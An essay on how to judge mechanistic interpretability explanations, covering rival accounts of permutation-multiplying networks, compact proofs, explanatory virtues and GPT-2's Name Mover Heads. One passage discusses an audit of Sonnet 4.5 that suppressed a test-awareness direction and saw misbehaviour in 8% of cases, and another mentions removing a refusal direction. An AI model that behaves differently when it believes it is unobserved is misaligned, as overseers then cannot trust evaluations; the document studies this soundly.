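Several replies concern research strategy. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that thinking about impact in advance steers people away from important science, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be used. Another commenter answers that most progress comes from modest improvements, so people who think such improvements can reduce the risks from AI should usually favour them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the case for the change "quietly broken" and criticises keeping interpretability's tools but judging them by a downstream measure.

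Joshi and colleagues raise a problem closer to ours. They argue that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out other explanations that would do equally well on the proxy but fail later. They also cite the poor results of sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar data. Google DeepMind takes such results to show the value of testing methods on tasks, while Joshi and colleagues take them to show that the training data hadn't determined which features would carry over to new cases. Both can be right, since a practical test can reveal a failure without showing why it happened or when to expect the next one.

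### Choosing research and defining correctness

Google DeepMind's argument is mainly about which research to do. A team can choose questions for their usefulness and still hold that usefulness doesn't affect whether the answers are true. Medical researchers choose diseases to study partly by how many people have them, but the number of patients doesn't determine what causes a disease.

The team goes further in one remark, saying that even attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks should be judged by their results on practical tasks. This could still be just a rule for deciding which methods deserve more effort. It becomes a theory of correct explanation only if we add that an account is correct *because* it helps with a task, and the team doesn't say that. The team suggests testing claims about understanding with falsifiable predictions. For example, if a single direction controls refusals,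 removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests.

Méloux and colleagues describe, but don't adopt, a pragmatic position that comes closer to the stronger view, according to which we judge explanations by their usefulness rather than their closeness to the truth. They cite van Fraassen for this position, but his theory still requires a direct answer to be true.

If usefulness defined correctness, anyone who edited a layer to make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome could claim that the layer had stored the tower's location. Such edits work in many layers, so the fact would count as stored in all of them, and saying that a layer stores it would mean only that editing the layer works. This standard would still rule out some claims, because many edits fail. But we would be judging claims about the model's normal operation by what happens after we change it.

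A pragmatist could set a stricter standard and count an account as useful only if it predicts the result of every intervention anyone might want to make. Then the claim that GPT-2 small tracks the order of the names in layer 8's MLP would fail, since it wrongly predicts what happens when we replace all of the MLP's activations. But this standard is just causal faithfulness. It would still allow both descriptions of the tiny network, in terms of h₃ or of h₁ + h₂, because they predict the same result for every intervention.

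Many uses of an explanation depend on a true account of how the model normally operates. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 was meant to find out how the model would behave when it didn't think it was in a test. If subtracting the direction only removed its awareness of the test, the 8% is evidence of that behaviour. If the subtraction also activated a path that produces bad behaviour, some of the 8% came from the edit. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this work. The auditors could check for them by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size and seeing whether the rate rises as much. If it did, they would have a reliable way to make the model misbehave, but they still wouldn't know how it behaves without the edit.

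## Networks that multiply permutations: rival accounts put to the test

Two teams trained the same kind of small network on the same task and published incompatible accounts of its algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who open their paper with this case, warn that researchers with no agreed way to choose between such accounts may suspend judgement or choose by personal preference. In this case, a third team found a way to compare the accounts by testing how much they could prove about the network using each one.

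### Shuffling five objects

A permutation is a rearrangement. Suppose five objects are in the order ABCDE. One permutation, the swap, exchanges the first two objects and gives BACDE. Another, the shift, moves the first object to the end and gives BCDEA. Doing the swap and then the shift gives ACDEB, while doing the shift first gives CBDEA, so the result depends on which permutation comes first.

Five objects have 120 permutations, and doing any two in turn has the same result as one of the 120. Each can also be undone, so the permutations form what mathematicians call a group. Each network receives the labels of two permutations and has to give the label of their combination. The labels are arbitrary, so nothing in the input shows what a permutation does to the objects. The networks trained on 40% of the 14,400 (120 × 120) possible pairs, memorised those, and much later began to get the others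 right.

The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron holds one number for every possible first permutation x and another for every possible second permutation y. It adds the two numbers that apply and outputs the sum, or 0 if the sum is negative (a function called ReLU). Its output then raises or lowers the score of each candidate answer z:

score(z) = Σᵢ uᵢ(z) × ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

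Some versions also add a constant for each answer. An account of the network has to explain how adding two numbers and setting negative sums to zero can combine two permutations.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, based their account on representations. A representation assigns each permutation a matrix, so that multiplying two permutations' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. The sign representation uses single numbers, +1 for permutations built from an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Both are among this group's seven irreducible representations, meaning those that do not split into smaller ones.

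On their account, the network does the following:

1. It looks up the matrices for x and y.
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix of the right answer.
3. For each candidate z, it multiplies the result by the inverse of z's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. This total, called the trace, is largest when z is right, because the product is then the identity matrix.

In the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects that z puts in the right place, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer with two objects swapped scores 2.

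In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Of the neurons, 7 used only the sign representation, 119 used only the standard one, and 2 never fired. The product matrix accounted for 11.3% of the variation in the standard neurons, but removing that part made the network do worse than guessing. Removing the much larger parts that reflected x and y separately made no difference.

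They left the second step largely unexplained. For the sign representation, they showed how neurons could multiply. If s and t are each +1 or −1, then

2st = |s + t| − |s − t|

and two ReLU neurons can produce each absolute value. They expected the network to multiply larger matrices in a similar way, but didn't show how. They were also puzzled that networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, called standard-sign.

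### Sorting permutations into cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave the first object in place. If we follow each of these with the same permutation, we get a coset of the subgroup. For example, if that permutation is the shift, the coset is the 24 permutations that move the first object to the last place. The subgroup has five cosets, which sort all 120 permutations by where the first object ends up.

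Stander and colleagues say that each neuron responds to cosets. One neuron might deal with whether the first object ends up last. Its numbers depend only on the place in the middle of the process, after the first permutation and before the second:

| Place after the first permutation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if the first permutation moves the first object here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
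| Number if the second permutation moves the object here to last place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two numbers cancel exactly when the places match, which is when the first object ends up last. With the shift and then the swap, they are −4 and 4, and A does finish last. With the swap and then the shift, they are 2 and −4. The sum is −2, so ReLU gives 0 and the neuron doesn't fire, even though A finishes first. A second neuron with the signs reversed would fire in this case. When either neuron fires, the network favours answers that don't put the first object last. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and final place rule out every answer except the right one.

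To find these neurons, Stander and colleagues compared each neuron's values with the cosets of all 156 subgroups. In 228 networks trained on permutations of five or six objects, over 99% of the neurons showed this pattern to some degree, and most showed it almost perfectly. In 126 of the 128 networks for five objects, removing the neurons without the pattern did not change the accuracy.

They found no sign of stored or multiplied matrices beyond the sign representation. They could explain why the scores nevertheless follow the traces. If a network counts the cosets that a candidate shares with the right answer, it is counting the objects in the right place, and the trace does the same. The scores therefore couldn't show which account was correct. (Chughtai and colleagues had in fact noticed cosets when they plotted their network's input weights, but doubted that the pattern meant anything.)

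The coset account had gaps as well. It doesn't determine which five numbers a neuron should use. We could add 1 to every number in the first row of the table and subtract 1 from every number in the second, and the sums would stay the same. But the numbers would no longer fit a single irreducible representation, whereas those in trained networks do. The account also doesn't guarantee that the whole network will work. If the numbers for two different places are almost equal, the neuron responds only weakly when it should respond.

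### Five numbers for every neuron

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of single neurons, but that neither had shown how the neurons work together. (This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov.)

Their account is easiest to picture with four objects. If we put the objects at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, every permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of space. These rotations and reflections form a representation, and each one just rearranges the corners. For five objects, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues call such a set of points a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation. If we pick a direction and measure how far each corner lies along it, we get five numbers that sum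 to zero, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. In the networks that fit the account, all 25 neurons for the standard representation use the same direction and therefore the same five numbers.

For example, the right answer for the swap followed by the shift is ACDEB. Suppose the candidate is ABCDE. For each object, we take the number for its place after the swap and subtract the number for the place it would have needed to be in for the candidate to be right. ReLU turns the difference into a penalty.

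| Object | Place after the swap | Place the candidate needs | Difference | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0 − (−2) = 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −2 − (−4) = 2 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 1 | −4 − 4 = −8 | 0 |

ABCDE gets a total penalty of 8 and the right answer gets none. The full formula also raises every candidate's score by the same amount, which doesn't affect their order. ReLU misses the error for E, but the differences always sum to zero, so a wrong answer with a negative difference must also have a positive one. The second set of neurons with reversed signs is therefore unnecessary.

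This also explains a result that Stander and colleagues had counted against the representation account. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the networks' loss (the error that training reduces) fell. In our example, absolute values would give a penalty of 16, twice what ReLU gives. If a network already gets the right answer, doubling every penalty widens that answer's lead over the others, which lowers the loss.

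The scores differ slightly from those of the trace account. The answer BCEDA puts one object in the right place, as ABCDE does, so the trace of the standard representation ranks them equally. But with these five numbers, BCEDA's penalty is only 4. Differences like this may account for some of the 15% of the variation that the traces left unexplained.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues prove that a neuron's numbers fit a ρ-set exactly when they fit both a single irreducible representation and the cosets of a subgroup. Their account also solves the puzzle about the standard representation. The smallest ρ-set for that representation has 5 points, so a full set of neurons takes 5² = 25. The smallest for standard-sign has 10 points and takes 100 neurons, most of the hidden layer. Ordering the other representations by the size of their smallest ρ-sets also matches how often networks learn each one, but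 Chughtai and colleagues had already published those frequencies, so this wasn't an advance prediction.

### Turning an account into a guarantee

To compare the accounts, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used a method that Jason Gross and others introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with less work.

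Their program takes the network's weights and the account, written as a label for each neuron, and does the following:

1. It builds an idealised network that fits the account exactly.
2. It calculates by how much the idealised network scores the right answer above every wrong one.
3. It calculates, from the differences between the two sets of weights, how far the real network could reduce that lead on each input.
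4. It counts the inputs on which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must get these right.

For example, if the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 7, the right answer wins by at least 3. If the real network can reduce the lead by as much as 12, it may well be right, but the program can't guarantee it. A false account produces an idealised network unlike the real one, so the guaranteed accuracy is poor, and it can't exceed the true accuracy.

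The ρ-set account saves work mainly in the second step. Its penalties depend only on how a candidate answer differs from the right one, so every question produces the same list of scores, assigned to different answers. The program can therefore run the idealised network on one question instead of all 14,400. Checking every input takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the group's size, while this program takes a number proportional to the square.

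Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on five objects and compared the results:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-set account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |

Although the guarantees averaged 50.4%, the ρ-set account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. In another 45, the researchers could see where the account failed, because either the neurons did not share one set of five numbers or some of the 25 combinations were missing. Without those 45 failures, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The account also gave useful guarantees for some networks trained on two other groups, but it visibly failed for 48% of the networks trained on one group and 78% of those trained on the other.

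The times don't include the work of finding the labels. The researchers ran that process several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best guarantee. Selecting labels this way can't make a guarantee false, but the whole procedure may not have saved any time.

They report no program for the matrix account, which doesn't explain how the neurons multiply. For the coset account, the program had to assume the worst case wherever the account leaves something open, and the possible error was always larger than the lead. The coset account may still be true, because all the networks they examined had coset neurons, and they admit that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. They treat a good guarantee as strong evidence for an account and a poor one as only weak evidence against it.

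### Is the account true, or only efficient?

Although the guarantee of accuracy is about outputs, its proof shows more than behavioural faithfulness because it uses the weights. The program compares the real network with the idealised one neuron by neuron, and succeeds only if they are close. If they are very close, they should also respond alike when someone removes a neuron or changes its value. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues replaced the weights of the networks they could explain with the idealised ones, the loss fell in every case. This is good evidence that those networks contain the structure the account describes.

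Stander and colleagues' interventions turned out to be weaker evidence. They had swapped the first permutation's numbers with the second's, reversed signs, added noise and replaced ReLU with the absolute value, and the results fitted the coset account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where counting starts again at 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the whole group and the one containing only 0, so it has no useful cosets. The effects still went in the same direction. For example, reversing one set of signs reduced accuracy to 0% in both kinds of network, and the absolute value lowered the loss in both. An intervention can support the coset account over a rival only if the two accounts predict different results.

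The proof doesn't single out one description of the mechanism either. It needs the idealised network's symmetry and one run to find the right answer's lead, but it doesn't need an explanation of that lead. We explained the lead by penalties for objects in the wrong place. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also rewrite their formula as a flat boundary, in the space of matrices, that separates the identity from the matrices of wrong answers. Both descriptions concern the same idealised network and would get the same guarantee in the same time. As with the XOR networks, more than one description can pass a strict test. But the original dispute was about more than wording, because each team had missed structure that the other had found.

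### Approximate cosets and other later work

Later researchers have looked for one account that covers more groups. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) bases its account on the Chinese remainder theorem. On a 12-hour clock, we can identify the hour from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. If these are 2 and 3, the hour is 11. The hours that share a remainder form a coset. The paper argues that networks use an approximate version of this method, even where exact cosets don't exist, by using sets of numbers that behave roughly like cosets. It connects this to the coset neurons found for permutations and proposes, as a testable hypothesis, that one algorithm covers both modular addition and permutations.

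If that is right, addition modulo 53 is a less clean example of a network without cosets. It has no exact cosets, so Stander and colleagues' account still can't apply to it unchanged, but a looser account based on approximate cosets might. That account would need its own test, since almost any smooth pattern of activations could look like an approximate coset. *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, a talk abstract, claims that seemingly conflicting accounts all describe this approximate algorithm, and that hundreds of separately trained networks share an equivalent geometry.

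Others have studied why training produces representations at all. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about certain groups in which order doesn't matter, such as addition modulo 53. In the limit of very many neurons, training from a random start spreads the neurons evenly over all the representations except the trivial one, which gives every element the same value. Each neuron gives a flawed signal, but the errors cancel and the correct signals add up. The theorem doesn't cover permutations of five objects, and networks of ordinary size use only some of the representations. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that this subset varies with the random start and that researchers still discover it only after training.

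These networks may also have learned less about groups than their accuracy suggests. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) tested whether networks treat the identity, the element that changes nothing, as special. Their accuracy on questions involving the identity tracked their accuracy on other questions. No network could reliably predict that combining an element g with the identity gives g if g had never appeared in training. This fits any account in which the network learns a separate set of numbers for each element, because it would have no useful numbers for g.

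### Could we prove anything about GPT-2 small?

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tested the method on transformers with one attention layer and no MLP, trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The main obstacle was small errors that follow no pattern and accumulate through the calculation. If an account provides no information about these errors, the proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the worst direction.

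This would get worse in a deeper network. Suppose each layer could triple an error in the worst case. Over the twelve layers of GPT-2 small, the error could grow by a factor of 3¹², or more than 500,000. The guarantee would then be too loose to be useful, even though the real error might be tiny.

A language model also lacks the symmetry that let one question stand for 14,400, and there is no general definition of a right answer for a proof to use. One could still try to prove something narrower, such as that GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" for a fixed list of names and sentence patterns. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found would serve as the idealised network, with every other head fixed at its average. But they found that after some ablations the circuit and the full network differed by almost as much as the normal lead of "Mary" over "John", so a worst-case proof would probably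 guarantee very little.

The 2024 paper suggests estimating how errors typically behave instead of bounding the worst case. That could make larger models manageable, but the result would no longer be a proof. It would depend on an assumption about which errors are typical, and a false account might score better than it deserves.

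## Proposed standards for a correct explanation of a network

A proof of accuracy can be a reason to prefer one explanation of a network over another, but so far such proofs work only for small networks. Researchers have recently proposed more general standards. One assumes that each network contains a single true explanation of its behaviour, another treats equivalent explanations as the same, and a third concerns the evidence each claim needs.

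### An explanation already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to extract. They call it the ur-explanation and define it as the idealised explanation of what a model does on some range of inputs, in terms of the structures it learned in training. Like Railton's ideal text, the ur-explanation gives researchers a target that doesn't depend on who is asking.

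An account is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation step by step. Formally, an account E implies activations sᵢ at each layer i, where the model's actual activations are xᵢ. E is faithful to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer, for all the inputs in question. If the tracing was right, Haiku's schoolbook account of 36 + 59 fails this test, even though it gives the right output.

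Ayonrinde and Jaburi's case for the ur-explanation relies on the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend scientific realism. Theories such as relativity predict new observations very accurately. This would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, so they are probably approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument twice:

1. Trained networks make accurate predictions about data they have never seen. This would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the world, so they must contain real representations and a real explanation.
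2. Suppose a researcher's account predicts a network's activations very well at every layer, and these activations are representations. It would be a miracle if the account were far from the ur-explanation, so it is probably close.

One proposed test for a representation comes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. If some activations in GPT-2 small represent the order in which "Mary" and "John" appear, we should be able to read the order off them, and removing this information should make the model worse at the task. Patching in the opposite order should also make the model mistake one order for the other.

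Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique, but no step of their argument concerns uniqueness. If two accounts predict a network's activations equally well, the argument supports both equally. The matrix and coset accounts of the permutation networks both made successful predictions, and both turned out to describe something real. A no-miracles argument should lead us to expect this, because it supports only the claim that an account is approximately true, and two different accounts can both be approximately true.

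Méloux and colleagues found many accounts of their XOR networks, and these are a harder test. Requiring an account to match every layer would rule out some of them. For instance, if a network computes "A or B" in two neurons, an account that mentions both neurons would match more closely than one that mentions only one of them.

However, if we keep asking for a closer match, we end up with a printout of the whole computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation". They accept it as a valid mechanistic explanation but not a good one, since it is neither concise nor illuminating. A more useful explanation has to leave something out, and different explanations can leave out different things. In one XOR network, the neuron S had three levels of activation, and each of the two rival explanations merged a different pair. We can't use "closely matches" to decide which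 merger is right.

The definition also compares activations only on ordinary inputs. On the four possible inputs, the made-up XOR network that outputs |p − q| has exactly the activations we would expect from the algorithm "OR and not AND", but their outputs differ once someone sets p to 0 and q to 1. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask that an explanation's causal structure match the model's at each stage. That requirement would exclude this algorithm, but it wouldn't settle the other XOR cases, where four formulas passed every swap the researchers tried.

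Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it and on the concepts they start from. Someone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, has already assumed that only a few features are active at once and that they combine linearly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that we can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision.

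Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as whatever lets us describe a system concisely, and how concisely we can describe a network depends on how much error we accept. A small, irregular activation may therefore be part of the structure at one precision and noise at another. This weakens the reply that the ur-explanation stays the same while people describe it more or less precisely. It would be safer to claim that a network has an ur-explanation at each level of precision, though the XOR networks are a reason to doubt that there is only one even at a given precision.

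### Weighing the virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, the companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask which of two valid explanations we should prefer. They collect "explanatory virtues" from several philosophical traditions. They take an explanation with more of these virtues to be more likely true, other things being equal. An explanation should fit the data it was built on and predict new data (fruitfulness). It should also be simple and consistent, explain many observations together, and appeal to general laws where it can.

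They define most of the virtues mathematically. Co-explanation, for instance, is the logarithm of

P(all the data, given E) / product of P(each data point, given E)

Suppose an account implies that a model will get two sentences either both right or both wrong, and that these outcomes are equally likely. If the model gets both right, the account gave that result a probability of ½, while two independent predictions with a probability of ½ each would have given it ¼. The ratio is 2, so the account gets a score of one bit for connecting the two results.

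Another virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks that a good explanation is hard to vary. On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, this means that no small change to the account increases

log(accuracy) − complexity

If an extra exception improves the fit by 2 bits but takes 5 bits to state, it lowers the total by 3 bits and isn't worth adding. This test is useful for preventing people from patching up a failed account. But it compares an account only with slight variations of itself, so two quite different accounts of one network can both be hard to vary.

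Judged by these virtues, a printout of the network's weights is a poor explanation. It is perfectly accurate and easy to test, but it is as complicated as the network and predicts nothing new. It is also easy to vary, since a small change to a single weight usually doesn't affect the model's performance.

These standards rely heavily on simplicity, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that how to measure it in interpretability is still an open question. The description length they use depends on background theory. For example, with the gates AND, OR and NOT, we need four gates to write XOR as "A or B, and not both", and five to write it as "not (both or neither)". If we add a gate for "neither", the second formula needs only three, while the first still needs four. These two formulas differ only in notation, but the ranking of accounts that really disagree could change in the same way. The choice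 of measure also matters in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that, for sparse autoencoders, switching from the number of active features to description length avoided unwanted splitting of features and gave a principled way to choose how many features to have.

They allow researchers who use explanations for different purposes to weight the virtues differently, and in a footnote they call the choice of explanation value-laden. An engineer who cares most about accuracy and a teacher who cares most about simplicity might then prefer different accounts of the same network. This makes the choice depend on the audience again, which fits badly with the idea that virtues are signs of truth, because if simplicity is evidence that an account is true, it is the same evidence for the engineer and the teacher.

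If two accounts of a network predict different results for some intervention, researchers can use explanatory virtues only to choose which to favor until someone runs the experiment. If the accounts agree on everything we could test, choosing the more convenient one does no harm. The risk arises when they disagree but the deciding experiment is too expensive or nobody has thought of it. Researchers then have to work with one of them, and their goals can reasonably influence which one they use, but they would be wrong to report that choice as a finding about the network.

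### When do two accounts say the same thing?

If several accounts pass every test, some of them may be the same account in different words. Sun and Toneva propose that two accounts are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They call the networks that fit an account its implementations, and measure the distance between two accounts by the distance between their sets of implementations.

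Their test doesn't require anyone to write the accounts down. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Take two networks whose algorithms we want to compare, and make variants of each by changing parts that don't contribute to the behaviour.
2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Check whether the first variant's activations are more like those of the other variant of the same network or those of the second network's variant. "More like" means that a linear map translates between them more accurately.
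3. Repeat this many times in both directions. If variants of the same network are always closer, the score is 0. If they are closer only half the time, the networks are indistinguishable by this test and the score is 1.

To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. Networks with the same program got high scores. Scores among the four sorting programs averaged 0.43, while scores between sorting and counting programs averaged 0.01.

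They then tried the Mary-and-John task. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit for it, and that Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. The scores agreed with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the account to a much larger one. However, two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

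They also prove limits on what similar activations can show. In simplified form,

distance between accounts ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + s

distance between accounts ≥ (r − s) / (L + 1)

Here r is the difference between the two networks' activations, and s covers various approximation errors. L measures how strongly a small change in a circuit can affect the activations. Each κ is the distance between the two most dissimilar networks that fit an account. If r is 5 and both s and L are 1, the accounts are at least 2 apart. But if r is 0 and each κ is 10, they could still be as much as 21 apart. κ is larger for more abstract accounts because more varied networks fit them. So dissimilar activations can show that two accounts differ, but we may learn little from similar activations when the accounts are very abstract.

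The test has practical problems too. Making variants of a network requires already knowing which parts belong to the circuit, and researchers often disagree about that. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. Sun and Toneva got a score of 0.48 when they compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary next words with how it labels parts of speech, and it isn't clear what it would mean for the two to share half an algorithm.

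A deeper problem is that whether a network fits an account depends on which alignment maps we allow. If we allow every map, all accounts of a task become equivalent under the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem. If we instead treat the complete network as its own account and allow only one map, even a trivial change to the weights produces a different account. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that their notion of equivalence depends on a chosen level of abstraction.

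Once we have chosen the maps, the principle helps us tell which disagreements from earlier sections are only about notation. If we match steps to whole neurons and let a high activation mean either "true" or "false", any network that fits "A or B, and not both" also fits "not (both or neither)", so these two explanations differ only in notation. But "OR and not AND" and "OR differs from AND" imply different results for an intervention. If two researchers agree on which neurons stand for OR and AND, at most one of those explanations can be right.

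Some accounts are neither equivalent nor in conflict. Every permutation network that fits the account with five evenly spaced points also has coset neurons, but a network could have coset neurons without fitting that account. The five-point account is therefore a more specific version of the coset account. The two are not equivalent under Sun and Toneva's definition, but nobody has to choose between them, and the more specific one is more informative if it is true.

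### What kind of evidence does a claim need?

Joshi and colleagues don't ask for a unique explanation. They want each claim to name the quantity it is about and the interventions that would measure it, and they sort claims with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions:

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations go together with this output? | Probes |
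| Intervention | Does changing these activations change the output, on average? | Ablation and patching |
| Counterfactual | For this particular input, would the output have been different? | The same run with one thing changed |

Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. In one example, a probe could read parts of speech from the language model BERT with over 97% accuracy, and people often took this to show that BERT represents parts of speech. But when other researchers removed the information the probe had used, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, so the model may hardly have used that information.

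Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. In a typical case, a paper reports a patching experiment and then calls some part of the network *the* circuit for a behaviour. Patching can show that changing the part is enough to change the output, but not that the network needs the part or that no other part could do the same. The count is rough because it relies on the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely by convention.

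Joshi and colleagues judge a representation by the "interventional queries it supports", meaning the questions about interventions it lets us answer correctly. Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry, so we don't ask which is true. Similarly, two descriptions of a network are equivalent for this purpose if they give the same answers under every available intervention. This standard accepts both descriptions of the tiny network that copies its input, provided we state each one in full. Unlike Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Joshi and colleagues make no claim about which hidden entities really exist.

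This brings them close to pragmatism, which they discuss at some length. They describe William James and John Dewey's view that an idea's meaning lies in the practical difference it makes, so that two theories with identical predictions and interventions are equivalent in practice. They think interpretability researchers adopt this view whenever they ask whether an explanation helps to predict failures. But they warn that "pragmatism without discipline can become an excuse for vagueness" if researchers claim success on easy tests and avoid asking whether the results generalise. Their section on van Fraassen covers his constructive empiricism but not his theory of why-questions. On their reading, he would let us use a sparse autoencoder's features for prediction and control without claiming that they are the model's real concepts.

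One objection is that the ladder suits patients better than networks. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, so she can never observe what would have happened without the drug. With GPT-2 small, we can run the same sentence again with one head ablated. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable. They have a partial answer to the objection, because a counterfactual also has to specify what stays fixed. When we ablate the Name Mover Heads, for example, we have to decide whether to let the backup heads respond. Once we've decided, we can run the experiment. The claims that remain hard to verify are those about human concepts, such as what a model would have said if it had been less honest, because nobody knows exactly which activations to change.

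A more serious objection is that the standard seems to depend on the investigator. Which accounts count as equivalent depends on which interventions are available, and somebody chooses those. Joshi and colleagues accept this and compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. The example also offers a reply to the objection, because one filing is magnetised whether or not anyone has a magnet. Similarly, a researcher who runs few experiments will be left with more accounts that she can't tell apart, but she can't make a false account true by refusing to test it.

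A researcher can mislead people if she doesn't say which interventions she used, or if those interventions don't suit her claim. It therefore helps if she writes down her choices before looking at the results.

### A specification for the Name Mover Heads

Take the claim that GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" because its Name Mover Heads copy "Mary" to the output. It sounds definite, but it leaves several things open, and an audience is free to settle them:

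| What the audience may choose | An engineer's choice | What another audience might choose |
|---|---|---|
| Model and inputs | GPT-2 small, on sentences of the Mary-and-John pattern | A Pythia model, or ordinary text |
| Behaviour | How far the right name's score exceeds the wrong one's, on average | How often the right name wins |
| Contrast | "Mary" or "John", so ablated heads get their average over similar sentences with unrelated names | "Mary" or any other word, which calls for a different ablation |
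| Level of detail | Whole attention heads, with no learned alignment map | Single connections, or only features of the sentence |
| Precision | Correct to within 15% of the normal lead | Correct to within 5% |

These choices determine which question we are asking and how exact the answer has to be. The audience has no say in what happens when someone runs the experiments. For the engineer's choices, Wang and colleagues reported the relevant results in 2022:

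| Intervention | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the Name Mover Heads with their outputs from sentences about other people | Whether these heads contribute to the lead | The lead shrank sharply |
| Ablate the Name Mover Heads and let other heads respond | Whether the network needs them | The lead fell by 5% |
| Ablate every head outside the 26-head circuit | Whether the circuit is enough by itself | 87% of the lead remained |
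| Ablate the most damaging sets of heads they could find, in circuit and network alike | Whether the two still agree | They differed by up to 3.09 logits |

The first result supports the claim that these heads help to put "Mary" ahead. The second rules out the stronger claim that the network can't do so without them. If we also held the other heads at their original values, so that no backup could take over, the claim would predict a much larger drop than 5%. That intervention would need its own row. The evidence fits the claim that the Name Mover Heads normally copy "Mary" to the output, raising it above "John", and that other heads do most of this copying when we ablate the Name Mover Heads.

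The 26-head circuit keeps 87% of the lead. The 13% loss is within the engineer's 15% limit but exceeds the stricter one. The two audiences can disagree about whether the circuit is good enough, but the measured loss is the same for both.

These results are all averages or extreme cases from many sentences. Someone who wants to know about one sentence has to run the ablation on it, because "John" could win in a few sentences even if the average drop is small. The claim doesn't automatically extend to other models either. The Pythia models seem to use a different circuit, so every row would have to be rerun for them.

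An auditor could choose a coarser level of detail and claim only that the network favours the name that occurs once. She could then ignore the table of ablations and vary the sentences instead, for example by mentioning "Mary" a second time. If she also claimed that the 26 heads are *the* mechanism and behave just like the full network whatever we do to them, the table's last row would show that she was wrong.
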